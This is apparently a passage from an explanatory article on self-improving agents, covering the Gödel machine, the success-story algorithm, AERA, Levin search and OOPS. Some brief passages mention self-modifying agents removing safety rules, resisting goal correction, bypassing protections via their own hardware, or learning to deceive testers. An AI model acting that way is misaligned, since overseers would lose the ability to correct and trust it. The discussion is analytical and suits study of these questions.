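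The theorem also does not guarantee the best possible program. Schmidhuber points out that it holds for whatever initial proof searcher the designers choose, including a very bad one. A bad searcher makes rewrites easier to justify. If the searcher in the worked example could never find anything else, waiting would be worth only 100,000 points. The rewrite that deletes the searcher would then pass with 199,800 points and count as globally optimal, even if there is a program earning 0.9 points per step that the searcher can't find.

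*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, defines a "Gödel agent" as the most adaptable and self-improving agent with respect to a stated family of environments. It is unrelated to the coding system of the same name. To qualify, an agent has to score well across many of those environments. Schmidhuber's theorem instead compares one machine's options at a single moment, so a machine can satisfy it and still do badly.

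### Does the theorem cover only the first rewrite?

The target theorem is about a single switch at a specific time. After that switch, the machine may be running a completely different program, with a different proof searcher or none at all. Schmidhuber himself asks what stops later changes from being destructive, both in his list of frequently asked questions and in a lecture for Serious Science.

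Schmidhuber replies that the first proof already takes later rewrites into account. The left-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of the machine's remaining life after the switch, including the effects of every change its successors will make. If one of those changes were going to ruin the machine soon after the switch, the left-hand side would be low and the proof would fail. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one. The machine doesn't need a separate method for improving how it improves itself, because one comparison covers the effects at every level.

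The worked example supports this reply. The two forms of the first rewrite are equally good until step 100,000, and the machine can distinguish them only by comparing what each successor does after that.

But Schmidhuber also claims that a proof of the target theorem shows that the rewrite is good for all the later self-modifications it affects. The inequality covers only their combined effect. Suppose a rewrite would immediately raise the reward rate to 0.4, but the new program will make an edit at step 900,000 that stops it from earning anything more. It would earn 899,000 × 0.4 = 359,600 points, compared with 279,700 from waiting, so the machine could justify the switch even if it could prove that the later edit would happen.

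The successor may also use a different acceptance rule. Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to replace its axioms and even its target theorem if it can prove that doing so is useful. If the successor accepts changes by trial and error, the Global Optimality Theorem doesn't apply to those changes. They are supported only by the original proof that switching to the successor would be better overall than waiting.

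Such a proof can also be difficult to find. If the successor keeps a proof searcher, the machine has to reason about what will follow from proofs it hasn't seen yet. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, may prevent this.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented designs for a working Gödel machine at a conference on artificial general intelligence in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and followed it with *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). The machine was still unfinished in October 2013, when Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that construction was "currently ongoing work".

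By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system for experimenting safely with code that inspects and changes itself. It translates programs from the language Scheme and runs them on a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software. A running program can read and change its own source code, the values of its variables and the record of which functions are waiting for others to finish. It can do the same to other running programs. A program can easily disable itself this way, but he says it can't crash the virtual machine.

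Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, that of letting a machine decide when to inspect itself. An agent that could edit itself only at 2 a.m. would have unlimited access to its own code but no control over when to use it. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

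Sleight also avoids the "reflective tower" of earlier self-inspecting languages, in which an interpreter runs each program, another interpreter runs that interpreter, and so on, in theory without end. Steunebrink objected that if there is always another level to inspect, no final level defines the rules by which the whole machine operates. Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of its saved states, which he called a "reflective bungalow".

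The reasoning part was unfinished. Steunebrink was still working on how to describe Sleight's operating rules inside a program that runs on Sleight. The machine would need that description to prove anything about itself. He noted that automated reasoning methods usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code, including the code of its own theorem prover. He didn't yet know how well existing theorem provers would work for this, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle.

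Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and just wait for results. He thought people might need to interact with such systems, test them occasionally and correct them, much as they do with children. He was therefore also working on AERA, an architecture in which a system grows from experience.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) surveys more recent systems and finds that practical self-improving agents have replaced formal proof with statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

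### Does the guarantee transfer to introspective programs?

Zhang and colleagues also claim to have extended Schmidhuber's guarantee to another kind of self-improving program. Their *introspective self-improvement program* reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the simulated run and outputs a modified version of itself, which runs next. They show that such a program exists using Kleene's second recursion theorem, which states that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f is the procedure "simulate, evaluate and modify", then e simulates, evaluates and modifies its own code.

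They replace the general evaluator with one that accepts a change only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and they replace the general modifier with the Gödel machine's proof searcher. They also add the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function. They claim that the resulting program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and that Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee therefore applies to it.

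With these replacements, the result is nearly true by construction. Zhang and colleagues write that the modified program "is the Gödel machine" in a different architecture. The guarantee comes from the acceptance rule, not from introspection, so an introspective program that scores its simulated runs in some other way doesn't get it. In the same paper, they write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" because it can simulate itself for only a limited time.

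They also claim that every successor keeps the ability to introspect, so that the process can continue indefinitely. Their theorem covers only "viable" sequences of programs, defined as those in which every program before the last is introspective, so it doesn't show that a real sequence of rewrites will be viable. A Gödel machine can prove that it should delete its searcher, as it would in the worked example if there were nothing left to find. Its successor would then no longer be introspective in the required sense.

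Timing is another problem. Zhang and colleagues count two systems as equivalent if they make the same rewrites in the same order and respond identically to the same inputs in between, regardless of how long each system takes. But simulating a program normally takes more steps than running it, and a Gödel machine's utility function counts those steps. If the axioms describe the original hardware but the program runs inside a slower simulation, a proof that switching is worthwhile may not hold for the simulated machine.

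Zhang and colleagues argue that an introspective program can eventually turn itself into any other program, so no safety rule written into its code is guaranteed to survive. Their proof relies on an evaluator that accepts every change and a specially chosen modifier for the last step. But by their own definition, a program modifies itself using the evaluator and modifier it already contains, so a program that accepts only proven improvements can't follow the steps in their proof. It could still remove a safety rule within its editable scope, but only if it proved its utility would be higher without the rule.

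## How can an agent that changes itself piece by piece keep only the changes that help?

An agent that can't prove a change beneficial can still try it, but it must then judge the change by its results and be able to undo it if they are bad. The success-story algorithm (SSA) undoes changes by restoring old parts of the policy, starting with the most recent change. A later approach, experience-based AI, builds the program from many very small parts, records how well each one does, and deletes those that do badly.

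### How the success-story algorithm works

In the version that Schmidhuber and colleagues published in 1997, the agent keeps a *stack*, a list in which it adds and removes entries only at the top. It repeats this cycle for its whole life:

1. It acts according to its policy until it selects an action that would change the policy, or until a check is due.
2. If it is about to change the policy, it first copies the components that will change onto the stack. Then it makes the change.
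3. If a check is due, SSA undoes any changes that fail the test below. It then adds a *tag* to the stack, recording the time and the total reward so far.

Suppose the stack holds k tags, from times t₁ to tₖ, and R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t. The *success-story criterion* is:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)]/(t − tₖ)

Each fraction is the average reward per time step from either the start of the agent's life or a tag until now. The criterion requires this average to increase with each later starting point.

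SSA begins with the newest tag. If the average since that tag is no higher than the average since the tag before it, SSA restores the components saved after the newest tag, removes the tag and tests the next one down. It stops at the first tag that passes. For the oldest tag, it compares the average since that tag with the average over the agent's whole life.

Suppose the greenhouse agent has earned 10 points by hour 100 and 30 points by hour 200, with a tag at each of those hours. At hour 300 it has 45 points and runs a check.

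| Measured from | Points earned since | Hours since | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 200 | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Hour 100 | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Start of life | 45 | 300 | 0.15 |

The average since hour 200 is below the average since hour 100, so SSA undoes every change the agent made after hour 200. The average since hour 100 is above the lifetime average, so SSA keeps the changes made between hours 100 and 200. It then adds a tag for hour 300.

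Each comparison tests whether the agent earned more points per hour after a tag than in the period just before it, because the longer average combines both periods. The agent earned 0.2 points per hour between hours 100 and 200 but only 0.15 afterwards, so the later changes fail. It earned 0.1 points per hour before hour 100 and has averaged 0.175 since, so the earlier changes pass.

High earlier rewards can therefore keep a change in place for a long time. If the agent earned nothing after hour 300, the changes made between hours 100 and 200 would pass every check until hour 450, when the average reward since hour 100 would have fallen to 0.1.

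SSA can also undo a good change if conditions get worse soon after the agent makes it. Suppose winter begins at hour 300 and would cut the agent's earnings to 0.05 points per hour, but a new change raises them to 0.08. At hour 400, the average since hour 300 is 0.08 and the average since hour 100 is about 0.143. Because the more recent average is lower, SSA undoes the change even though it helped.

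SSA works for changes of any size. Schmidhuber and colleagues treat learning methods as ordinary actions, so an agent could train a neural network or run a statistical analysis of its history, then use SSA to evaluate the resulting policy. Computation time counts, so a slow method has to improve the policy enough to make up for the time it uses. They also combined SSA with Levin search, which favours short, fast programs. An agent could even replace its entire policy in one step, as long as it saved the old one on the stack first.

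### What SSA guarantees

The success-story criterion holds at the end of every check, even if the agent's observations leave out something relevant about its situation, a case the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover. But the criterion only describes the changes that are left, and Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that there may be none. For example, a long enough winter would remove every change the greenhouse agent had made.

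They argue that an SSA agent "cannot help getting better" if it keeps trying changes and some of the changes it can make lead to lasting increases in reward. They don't estimate how long this would take. The agent may never find the best policy, and it may earn less in one month than in the month before. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, only an empty history of changes can satisfy the criterion.

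The agent also judges each change from a single run of experience, so frequent checks make it more likely to keep some bad changes and remove some good ones by chance.

Changing conditions caused a problem in a small unofficial reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*. Its agent learns to reach the four corners of a 5×5 maze, one corner at a time. Reward drops at the start of each new task, and under the strict criterion this drop made the agent undo its changes one after another, back to the start of its life. The reimplementation therefore exempts each change from testing for its first 200 steps.

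With this exemption, the agent reached the goal in 83% of the late episodes of each task, averaged over ten runs, compared with 70% without SSA. An agent that started every task from scratch reached it in 100%, so carrying the old policy forward did more harm than good, with or without SSA. These results are weak evidence about the original system, because these mazes are easy to relearn and the learning method differs from the one used in 1997. But the chain of undoing follows from the criterion itself, so it could affect any SSA agent whose tasks suddenly get harder.

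### A policy that edits itself

SSA determines which changes to keep, but the agent also needs a way to generate them. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1995) introduced *incremental self-improvement*, in which the policy contains the instructions that change it.

In the 1997 version, the policy is a row of cells, each with a probability for every possible instruction. The agent draws an instruction according to these probabilities, runs it, then draws the next one. Most instructions do arithmetic or move numbers around. *IncProb* raises the probability of a chosen entry in a chosen cell by 15%. *EndSelfMod* ends a series of such changes and helps determine when the next check happens.

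IncProb can raise its own probability, so the agent can change how often it modifies itself and which cells it modifies. The agent can't edit SSA or the stack, so a bad change can't delete the means of undoing it. Each probability also has a minimum, 0.001 in the experiments, so the agent never completely stops trying any instruction.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this design on five functions of increasing difficulty: x + y, x + y − z, and the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. In each trial the agent received random values of x, y and z and had to put the answer in a particular storage cell. An answer within 0.0001 of the correct value earned one point and ended the trial. The agent had 50 program cells and seven instructions. It started with the easiest function and moved on to harder ones as its reward rate rose.

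After about 940 million instruction cycles, or about 100 million trials, the agent could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x, and then squared three times. Only about 200 of the agent's roughly 500,000 self-modifications were still in force at the end. The agent used IncProb much more often soon after it started, then much less when there was little left to learn.

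Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials to find a program for the last function, about a billion times as many as the agent used. But the agent could also learn from a sequence of easier tasks, while the estimate covers only the hardest one. They don't report a run without SSA or one with a fixed learning method on the same sequence, so it isn't clear how much the self-editing contributed. They also say it is hard to tell how much the agent used self-modification to learn how to modify itself.

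Another weakness is the timing of the checks, which in this experiment came only after the agent had earned five more rewards. A change that left the agent answering correctly only by chance could not be removed until it had guessed five correct answers.

In a harder task, two agents had to cooperate in a world of 600×500 pixels. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the door to the goal. At first an agent reached the goal only about once in 300,000 cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60 (the mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

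### Experience-based AI

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, argue that research on self-improvement concentrates on whether an agent can verify a proposed change and neglects where the proposal comes from. In their approach, experience-based AI, the proposals come from patterns the agent has observed. They expect an agent in a rich and largely unknown environment to change itself constantly while it is also pursuing its goals. They conclude that its changes should be:

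- *fine-grained*, so that each one affects very little of the program
- *additive*, so that the agent adds new parts next to the old ones and doesn't overwrite them
- *tentative*, so that a new part starts with a low confidence score
- *rated over time*, so that the score follows the part's actual performance
- *reversible*, so that the agent can remove a part that does badly.

Their paper defines a class of systems and reports no experiments. They cite AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, as a proof of concept. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues described AERA in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*.

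AERA's small parts are called *models*. Each model links a cause to an effect, such as "if the heater is at 3, the greenhouse will be two degrees warmer in an hour". AERA can use this model in both directions: if the heater is at 3, it predicts the warming, and if its goal is to warm the greenhouse by two degrees, it derives the subgoal of setting the heater to 3. Chains of models connect the goals that the designers set to commands that the hardware can carry out.

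AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for events that came before the failure or success and builds models that treat them as possible causes. Nivel and colleagues describe this as closer to guessing than to proving, since it relies on the rule of thumb that causes come before effects.

Experience then separates the good guesses from the bad ones. If a model has made e predictions and e⁺ of them came true, its reliability is:

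e⁺ / (e + 1)

The added 1 keeps a new model's score low. One correct prediction out of one gives a reliability of 0.5, nine out of ten gives 0.82, and 90 out of 100 gives 0.89. When several models form a chain, AERA multiplies their reliabilities, so a prediction based on three models with a reliability of 0.8 each has a likelihood of about 0.51. This likelihood helps determine which computations AERA runs first.

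If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA phases it out. The model keeps making predictions, but AERA hides them from the models still in regular use. If the hidden predictions prove accurate, the model returns to regular use. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

The reliability formula has the same problem as SSA's long averages. If the threshold is 0.5, a model that has been right 900 times out of 1,000 would have to be wrong 800 times in a row before its score fell below the threshold. To decide when to phase out a model, Nivel and colleagues therefore use a second reliability score, calculated as if the model had made only a fixed number of predictions.

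AERA can also restrict a model that works only in some situations. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that any bus will go to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19 go there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 don't. AERA adds models that allow the original prediction for yellow buses on line 19 and block it for other yellow buses, so it doesn't have to rewrite the original model.

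AERA is not allowed to change the part of itself that runs and schedules its models, or the part that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues protect the motivations because an agent that could rewrite them might break the constraints its designers had imposed. Steunebrink and colleagues also protect them, so that people can correct the agent's goals while it is running. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would resist such correction. Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming can't rule out more sophisticated ways of bypassing this protection, such as an agent operating on its own hardware.

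### What AERA learned

Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA system called S1 by having it watch two people talk in a simulated video conference. Each person appeared to the other as an animated figure, with a table of objects between them. S1 received their movements, their words from a speech recogniser and the pitch of their voices. Its starting program included basic commands, such as moving and grabbing, and a few top-level goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". S1 then had to take over either person's role.

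In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to pick up cubes and spheres and put them in particular places. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and then played both roles without an error. It learned to connect the word "there" with a pointing gesture, and it learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words. The developers gave S1 no grammar. After watching for about 20 hours (some 8,000 turns), S1 again played both roles without an error. It had also seen the interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When the human interviewee deliberately gave long answers early in the interview, S1 interrupted too, although it had not seen that situation.

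These results are impressive for a system that started with so little, but the tests were narrow. S1 talked to the same people it had watched, and in the first experiment both were its developers. Nivel and colleagues looked for errors by reviewing videos of the conversations, which ran to tens of minutes in each role in the second experiment. In a separate statistical analysis, S1's timing closely matched the humans', though its behaviour was somewhat simpler.

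The experiments also don't show S1 improving how it learns. Its models changed, but a fixed procedure built and rated them, so Everitt and colleagues wouldn't count these changes as self-modification. AERA can model its own operation and adjust some of its settings, including the threshold for deleting models, but Nivel and colleagues didn't use this ability in S1.

Steunebrink and colleagues nevertheless argue that an experience-based system improves itself recursively. Better models help it pursue its goals and explore, which gives it better experience for building further models. Their argument relies on curiosity, which leads the agent to test its guesses when it has nothing more important to do. AERA didn't yet have curiosity in 2013 and learned only when something unexpected happened.

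### The case against proofs

Steunebrink and colleagues don't rely on proofs, partly because of Löb's theorem and partly because the real world cannot be described completely. They also argue that finding a change whose benefit the agent can prove requires either very powerful axioms or a search that probably takes too many resources. They add that a proof would help the agent optimise its utility function even if the designers had got that function wrong.

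The strongest of these reasons is the amount of computation the search needs. Nobody had built a working Gödel machine, while AERA had learned from live speech and movement. AERA finds candidate changes with little computation because a surprise indicates where its knowledge is wrong, whereas the Gödel machine's original search has no such guide. Steunebrink also told the Future of Life Institute that an agent won't have enough energy, time or information to act optimally.

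Incomplete knowledge of the environment is a problem for experience-based systems too. A model's reliability rating reflects how it did in past conditions, and conditions can change. Steunebrink and colleagues explicitly assume that the world has regularities the agent can exploit and isn't too deceptive, especially during early learning, when a teacher protects the agent. If this assumption fails, the ratings can mislead the agent just as false axioms can mislead a Gödel machine. An experience-based agent can lower a rating, but only after something has gone wrong.

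Nivel and colleagues also overstate one difficulty. They write that a Gödel machine must prove that all its cumulative future rewrites will remain beneficial, but the target theorem covers only the combined effect of those rewrites.

### What happens while a bad change is still being rated?

Nivel and colleagues say AERA doesn't need protection from destructive rewriting. A new model usually has lower reliability than established ones, so it shouldn't change AERA's behaviour much until it has proved reliable. They consider deletion safe because AERA deletes a model only after it has led to bad results, and then replaces it with better candidates. They admit that the rewrites would be useless if the agent had too little information or got misleading information from its environment.

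Experience-based AI, as Steunebrink and colleagues define it, is stricter about new parts. At first, a new part can only make predictions. It can't produce subgoals until enough of its predictions have come true, so the agent can delete a bad part before it affects anything outside the agent.

This protects the agent from parts that predict badly, but a part can predict well and still be dangerous to act on. Suppose the greenhouse agent notices that the temperature is usually above 20 °C after the gardener opens the vents. The gardener opens them on hot days, so the model "open vents lead to warmth" is right 19 times out of 20 and has a reliability of 0.90. On a frosty night, the agent uses this model in reverse and opens the vents to warm the greenhouse. The seedlings freeze, but the model's reliability falls only to 0.86.

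AERA can catch such mistakes by simulating the results of a subgoal before committing to it. If it had another model that connected open vents with cold air at night, the simulation could stop it from opening them. But an agent that has never seen the vents open at night won't have that model. AERA could add a condition that blocks the vent model on frosty nights, though only after it has lost the seedlings.

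New parts also have less influence partly because the agent can't act on every idea. Steunebrink and colleagues assume that it has limited resources and must set priorities, so it rarely acts on low-confidence ideas. But Nivel and colleagues point out that AERA considers less promising goals and predictions when it has computing power to spare. A weak new model may also be the best available if AERA has no established one for the situation.

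To save resources, AERA can also delete the models it has used least recently, even if they have worked well. A greenhouse agent might delete its knowledge of frost during the summer and have to learn it again in winter.

SSA offers less protection than AERA during this period, because an SSA agent's changes take full effect immediately. In the earlier example, the changes made after hour 200 were in force for 100 hours. If the agent had kept earning 0.2 points per hour, it would have had 50 points at the check instead of 45, and undoing the changes doesn't recover the missing five points. A Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is useful, and the proof is reliable as long as the machine's axioms are true.

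Steunebrink and colleagues recognise that small, tentative changes solve only part of the problem. They distinguish *epistemological integrity*, where a change doesn't break useful knowledge and skills, from *action integrity*, where it doesn't lead to actions that violate people's constraints. For action integrity they rely on people to test the agent as it grows, before it becomes too powerful or learns to deceive them. The agent would have to complete tasks while coming close to violating its constraints, starting with tasks where failure would do little harm. In 2016 they were still developing the theory behind such tests.

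### Undoing in order or rating each part

SSA evaluates all the changes the agent made between two checks together. Suppose the greenhouse agent earns 0.1 points per hour and then makes two changes, one that lowers its earnings by 0.05 points per hour and one that raises them by 0.1. It now earns 0.15, so SSA keeps both changes, although the agent would earn 0.2 with only the good one. An agent that rates each part separately might find the harmful change and remove only that one.

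Undoing changes in reverse order can also remove good ones. Suppose the agent adjusts its estimate of heat loss at hour 100 and improves its planner at hour 200. The gardener later fits better glass, which makes the heat-loss estimate wrong. To restore the old estimate, SSA has to undo the planner improvement first. AERA could phase out the heat-loss model and leave everything else in place.

But later changes often depend on earlier ones, and undoing the latest changes first avoids removing one that a later change still needs. If the greenhouse agent changes its predictor to ten-minute forecasts and then adapts its planner to read them, SSA can't restore the old predictor while keeping the new planner. It only restores policies that the agent has already run. An agent that undoes changes separately can end up with a combination it has never tried, such as the new planner with the old predictor,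 and discover the mismatch only when it fails.

Rating parts separately also requires something to measure for each part. An AERA model can be rated by whether the event it predicts happens. The weight that the greenhouse planner gives to fuel doesn't predict anything, and its effect on total reward is mixed up with the effects of everything else. SSA can still evaluate a change to that weight because it needs only the total reward. For the same reason, it can evaluate a change to the way the agent learns, which couldn't be done with the reliability scores of S1's models.

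## Can an agent that searches for programs modify itself incrementally?

An agent that finds programs by generating and testing candidates can modify itself incrementally if it searches through changes to its current program or reuses code that solved earlier tasks. The classic methods seem to allow only whole-program replacement, because they start every search from scratch and look for a complete program. Several incremental methods keep at least part of the classic methods' guarantees.

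### Levin search

Most of these methods build on one that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search works on problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The designers give every program q a probability P(q), usually a higher one for shorter programs. The search then works as follows:

1. Set a time limit of T steps, starting with T = 1.
2. Run each program q for at most P(q) × T steps, including the time it takes to check the output.
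3. If no program has solved the problem, double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would solve the problem in 50 steps. It gets enough time only when T is above 50,000, which first happens at T = 65,536. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so each round takes at most T steps, and all the rounds up to this one take at most 131,071 steps in total.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) calls a search *n-bias-optimal* if it finds any solution that has probability P and running time t within n × t/P steps. In the example, t/P is 50,000. Levin search needs at most 4 × t/P steps, not counting the overhead of switching between programs. Repeating the earlier rounds at most doubles the number of steps, and overshooting the right time limit at most doubles it again.

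The slowdown doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If some program can factorise a k-digit number in f(k) steps, Levin search can do it in a constant times f(k) steps. But the constant includes 1/P, where P is the program's probability. If the program is 100 bits long and each bit halves P, 1/P is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The method can still work when a short program solves the problem. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested a restricted version in a maze with 952 free squares, where the agent could sense only whether the way ahead, left or right was free. After about 97 million steps, Levin search found a program of four instructions that produced a shortest path of 127 steps. The program goes forward to the fifth opening on the left and turns left, six times in all. Random search and two versions of Q-learning that weren't given the agent's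 exact position failed to solve the maze within a billion steps. A version of Q-learning that was given the position needed only about 0.7 million.

Levin search can't find the best policy for an agent's whole life, because testing one candidate could take that long. The greenhouse agent could use Levin search to find a heating schedule that works in a simulation of yesterday's weather, but not to find the planner that will earn the most points this season.

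### Searchers that never change

Levin search is also of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as computing it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two large matrices. His method, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts with a formal definition of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It then runs three routines in parallel:

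- With 10% of the time, it goes through all possible proofs and lists every program that it can prove solves the problem for all inputs within a stated time bound.
- With another 10%, it calculates those time bounds for the current input.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the listed program with the lowest bound found so far.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the time HSEARCH takes on an input x is at most:

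5 · t(x) + d · time(t, x) + c

Here t(x) is the proven time bound for p, and time(t, x) is the time needed to calculate that bound. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x. If someone could prove that an unknown, faster method of multiplying matrices works, HSEARCH would come within a factor of five of its time bound on large enough matrices. But c doubles with every extra bit in the proof, so for a 1,000-bit proof, c has over 300 digits.

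AIXI(t,l) applies a similar idea to an agent that acts in an environment. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes an agent that considers programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program estimates its future reward, and the agent keeps only programs with a proof that they never overestimate it. In every cycle, the agent runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts the time per cycle at about 2ˡ × t. Even with a limit of 100 bits, the agent could have to run about 10³⁰ programs before each action.

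Both methods choose between complete programs, but neither modifies itself. The programs they find compute answers or select actions while the same search procedure keeps running. HSEARCH always divides its time in the same way and goes through the proofs in the same order. As Hutter wrote it, it also starts with an empty list for every new input, so it has to find the same proofs again. It could keep the list between inputs without losing its guarantee, because each proof covers all inputs. It would then have to find each proof only once, but its search method would still not improve.

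### Searching for changes instead of programs

Suppose the greenhouse program has six parts, and the agent has ten possible versions of each. There are then 1,000,000 possible complete programs, but changing one part of any program can produce only 6 × 9 = 54 others. If each test takes one day, the agent can test all 54 in under two months, while testing every complete program would take over 2,700 years.

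If each part affects the score independently, the agent can choose the best version of each part separately, so 54 tests are enough to find the best of the million programs. But parts often depend on each other. For the greenhouse to switch to ten-minute forecasts, the predictor and the planner must change together. If every single-part change lowers the score, an agent that changes one part at a time makes no further progress.

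The agent can then try changing two parts at once. There are 15 pairs of parts and 9 × 9 ways to change each pair, which adds 1,215 candidates, or a little over three years of daily tests. Groups of three add another 14,580. By the time it has tried all the ways to change all six parts together, the agent has tried every complete program.

Levin search can do this without a new method by searching over edits instead of programs and giving smaller edits higher probabilities. Suppose the designers give half the probability to single-part changes, a quarter to two-part changes and a quarter to complete programs, and divide each share equally. Each single-part change then has a probability of 1 in 108, each two-part change 1 in 4,860 and each complete program 1 in 4,000,000.

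If all the probability had gone to complete programs, each would have had a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. The agent now finds a useful single-part change about 9,000 times sooner, and a program that requires a complete rewrite takes at most about four times as long to find. The bound of four times t/P still applies, where P is the probability of the edit. Incremental search can therefore try large changes later instead of ruling them out.

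This scheme uses fixed probabilities, so the agent doesn't get better at choosing which edits to try. Newer coding agents use language models to propose promising edits. Earlier researchers tried to improve the choice by changing the probabilities or reusing code.

### Learning which instructions to try

In *adaptive Levin search*, the agent changes the instruction probabilities after each success. A separate set of probabilities covers each position in the program. When a search finds a solution, the agent moves the probability p of every instruction in it closer to 1:

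p → p + γ(1 − p)

It multiplies the probabilities of the other instructions at that position by 1 − γ. The learning rate γ is between 0 and 1.

With ten equally likely instructions and γ = 0.2, one update raises the probability of each instruction in the solution from 0.1 to 0.28 and lowers the others to 0.08. A three-instruction solution becomes about 22 times as likely, and a three-instruction program that shares no instructions with it becomes about half as likely. After ten updates that all favour other instructions, the second program would take about 800 times as long to find as at the start.

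Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore combined the method with the success-story algorithm (SSA), which undoes changes that no rise in reward has followed. They tested it in a 23×23 maze with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The agent had to find goals 1–4 in ten successive rounds, then goals 1–5 in another ten, and so on up to goals 1–7. It kept its probabilities when the set of goals changed. The table gives the steps, in thousands, that each method needed in the first round with each set:

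| Goals | Levin search | Adaptive Levin search | Adaptive Levin search with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 1–5 | 1,024 | 487 | 345 |
| 1–6 | 10,530 | 192 | 85 |
| 1–7 | 27,820 | 289 | 230 |

Adapting the probabilities didn't help with the first four goals, which had many easy solutions. With all seven goals, adaptive search with SSA was about 120 times as fast as plain Levin search. Over all 40 rounds, SSA reduced the total number of steps from 1.82 million to 0.87 million. At the end, 63 changes to the probabilities were still in force with SSA, compared with 996 without it.

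The route to goal 5 shows why undoing helped. Adaptive search shifted the probabilities strongly towards the simplest program that reached goal 5, although a slightly more complex program would also have reached it and was closer to the solution for goal 6. While the agent failed to find goal 6, its reward rate fell, so SSA undid some of the shift. Jump instructions then became more likely again, and the agent found goal 6 sooner.

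These totals show each method at its best, because Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates and reported the most favourable one. The choice mattered less with SSA, which let the agent solve every task in acceptable time at every learning rate. When the agent kept its probabilities but didn't use SSA, only low rates worked.

Keeping the learned probabilities also slowed the agent with SSA at one stage. It needed 345,000 steps in the first round of goals 1–5, but only 237,000 when it reset the probabilities beforehand. Each search is still near-optimal for the probabilities it starts with, but there is no longer a fixed bound relative to the original ones. An unlucky series of tasks could make a once-likely program very hard to find, and SSA would restore the earlier probabilities only after the reward rate had fallen.

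### Freezing solutions and building on them

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) avoids this loss by storing solutions instead of shifting probabilities after each success. When it solves a task, it turns the solution into frozen code, which later programs can call, or copy and then edit. For each new task, it divides its search time equally between two searches:

- It looks for *extensions* of the program that solved all the earlier tasks, and tests them only on the new task.
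- It looks for *fresh programs*, and tests them on all the tasks so far.

OOPS therefore tries incremental self-modification and whole-program replacement in parallel, and uses whichever succeeds first.

OOPS doesn't have to retest old tasks when it extends a program, because the new instructions never run on those tasks. It starts running a program while the program is still incomplete, and adds an instruction only when the program reaches the end of its code and requests one. The old program finished every earlier task without requesting more, so the extended program will also finish those tasks before it reaches the new instructions.

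Suppose a task requires a twelve-instruction program, and ten instructions are equally likely at each position. The probability of the complete program is 1 in 10¹². If the agent can reuse frozen code and has to add only three instructions, the probability is 1 in 1,000. If either program takes 100 steps to run, t/P is 10¹⁴ steps for the complete program and 100,000 for the addition. At a million steps per second, a computer would need over three years for the complete program and a tenth of a second for the addition.

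The saving shrinks as the store grows, because a program has to specify which piece of code to use. If specifying it takes three more instructions, the probability of the addition falls to 1 in a million. Schmidhuber expects that much of what OOPS learns will eventually be how to find and use its own earlier code.

Schmidhuber shows that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from dividing the time between two searches, doubling the time limit and undoing the effects of each test. In the worst case, the doubling slows the search by a factor of 4, as it does in Levin search, so a stricter count gives 16. Either way, the factor is small and doesn't depend on the task. The bound also holds for the original probabilities, because freezing code never makes an existing program less likely. If the old solutions are useless, OOPS loses little time.

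### Towers of Hanoi

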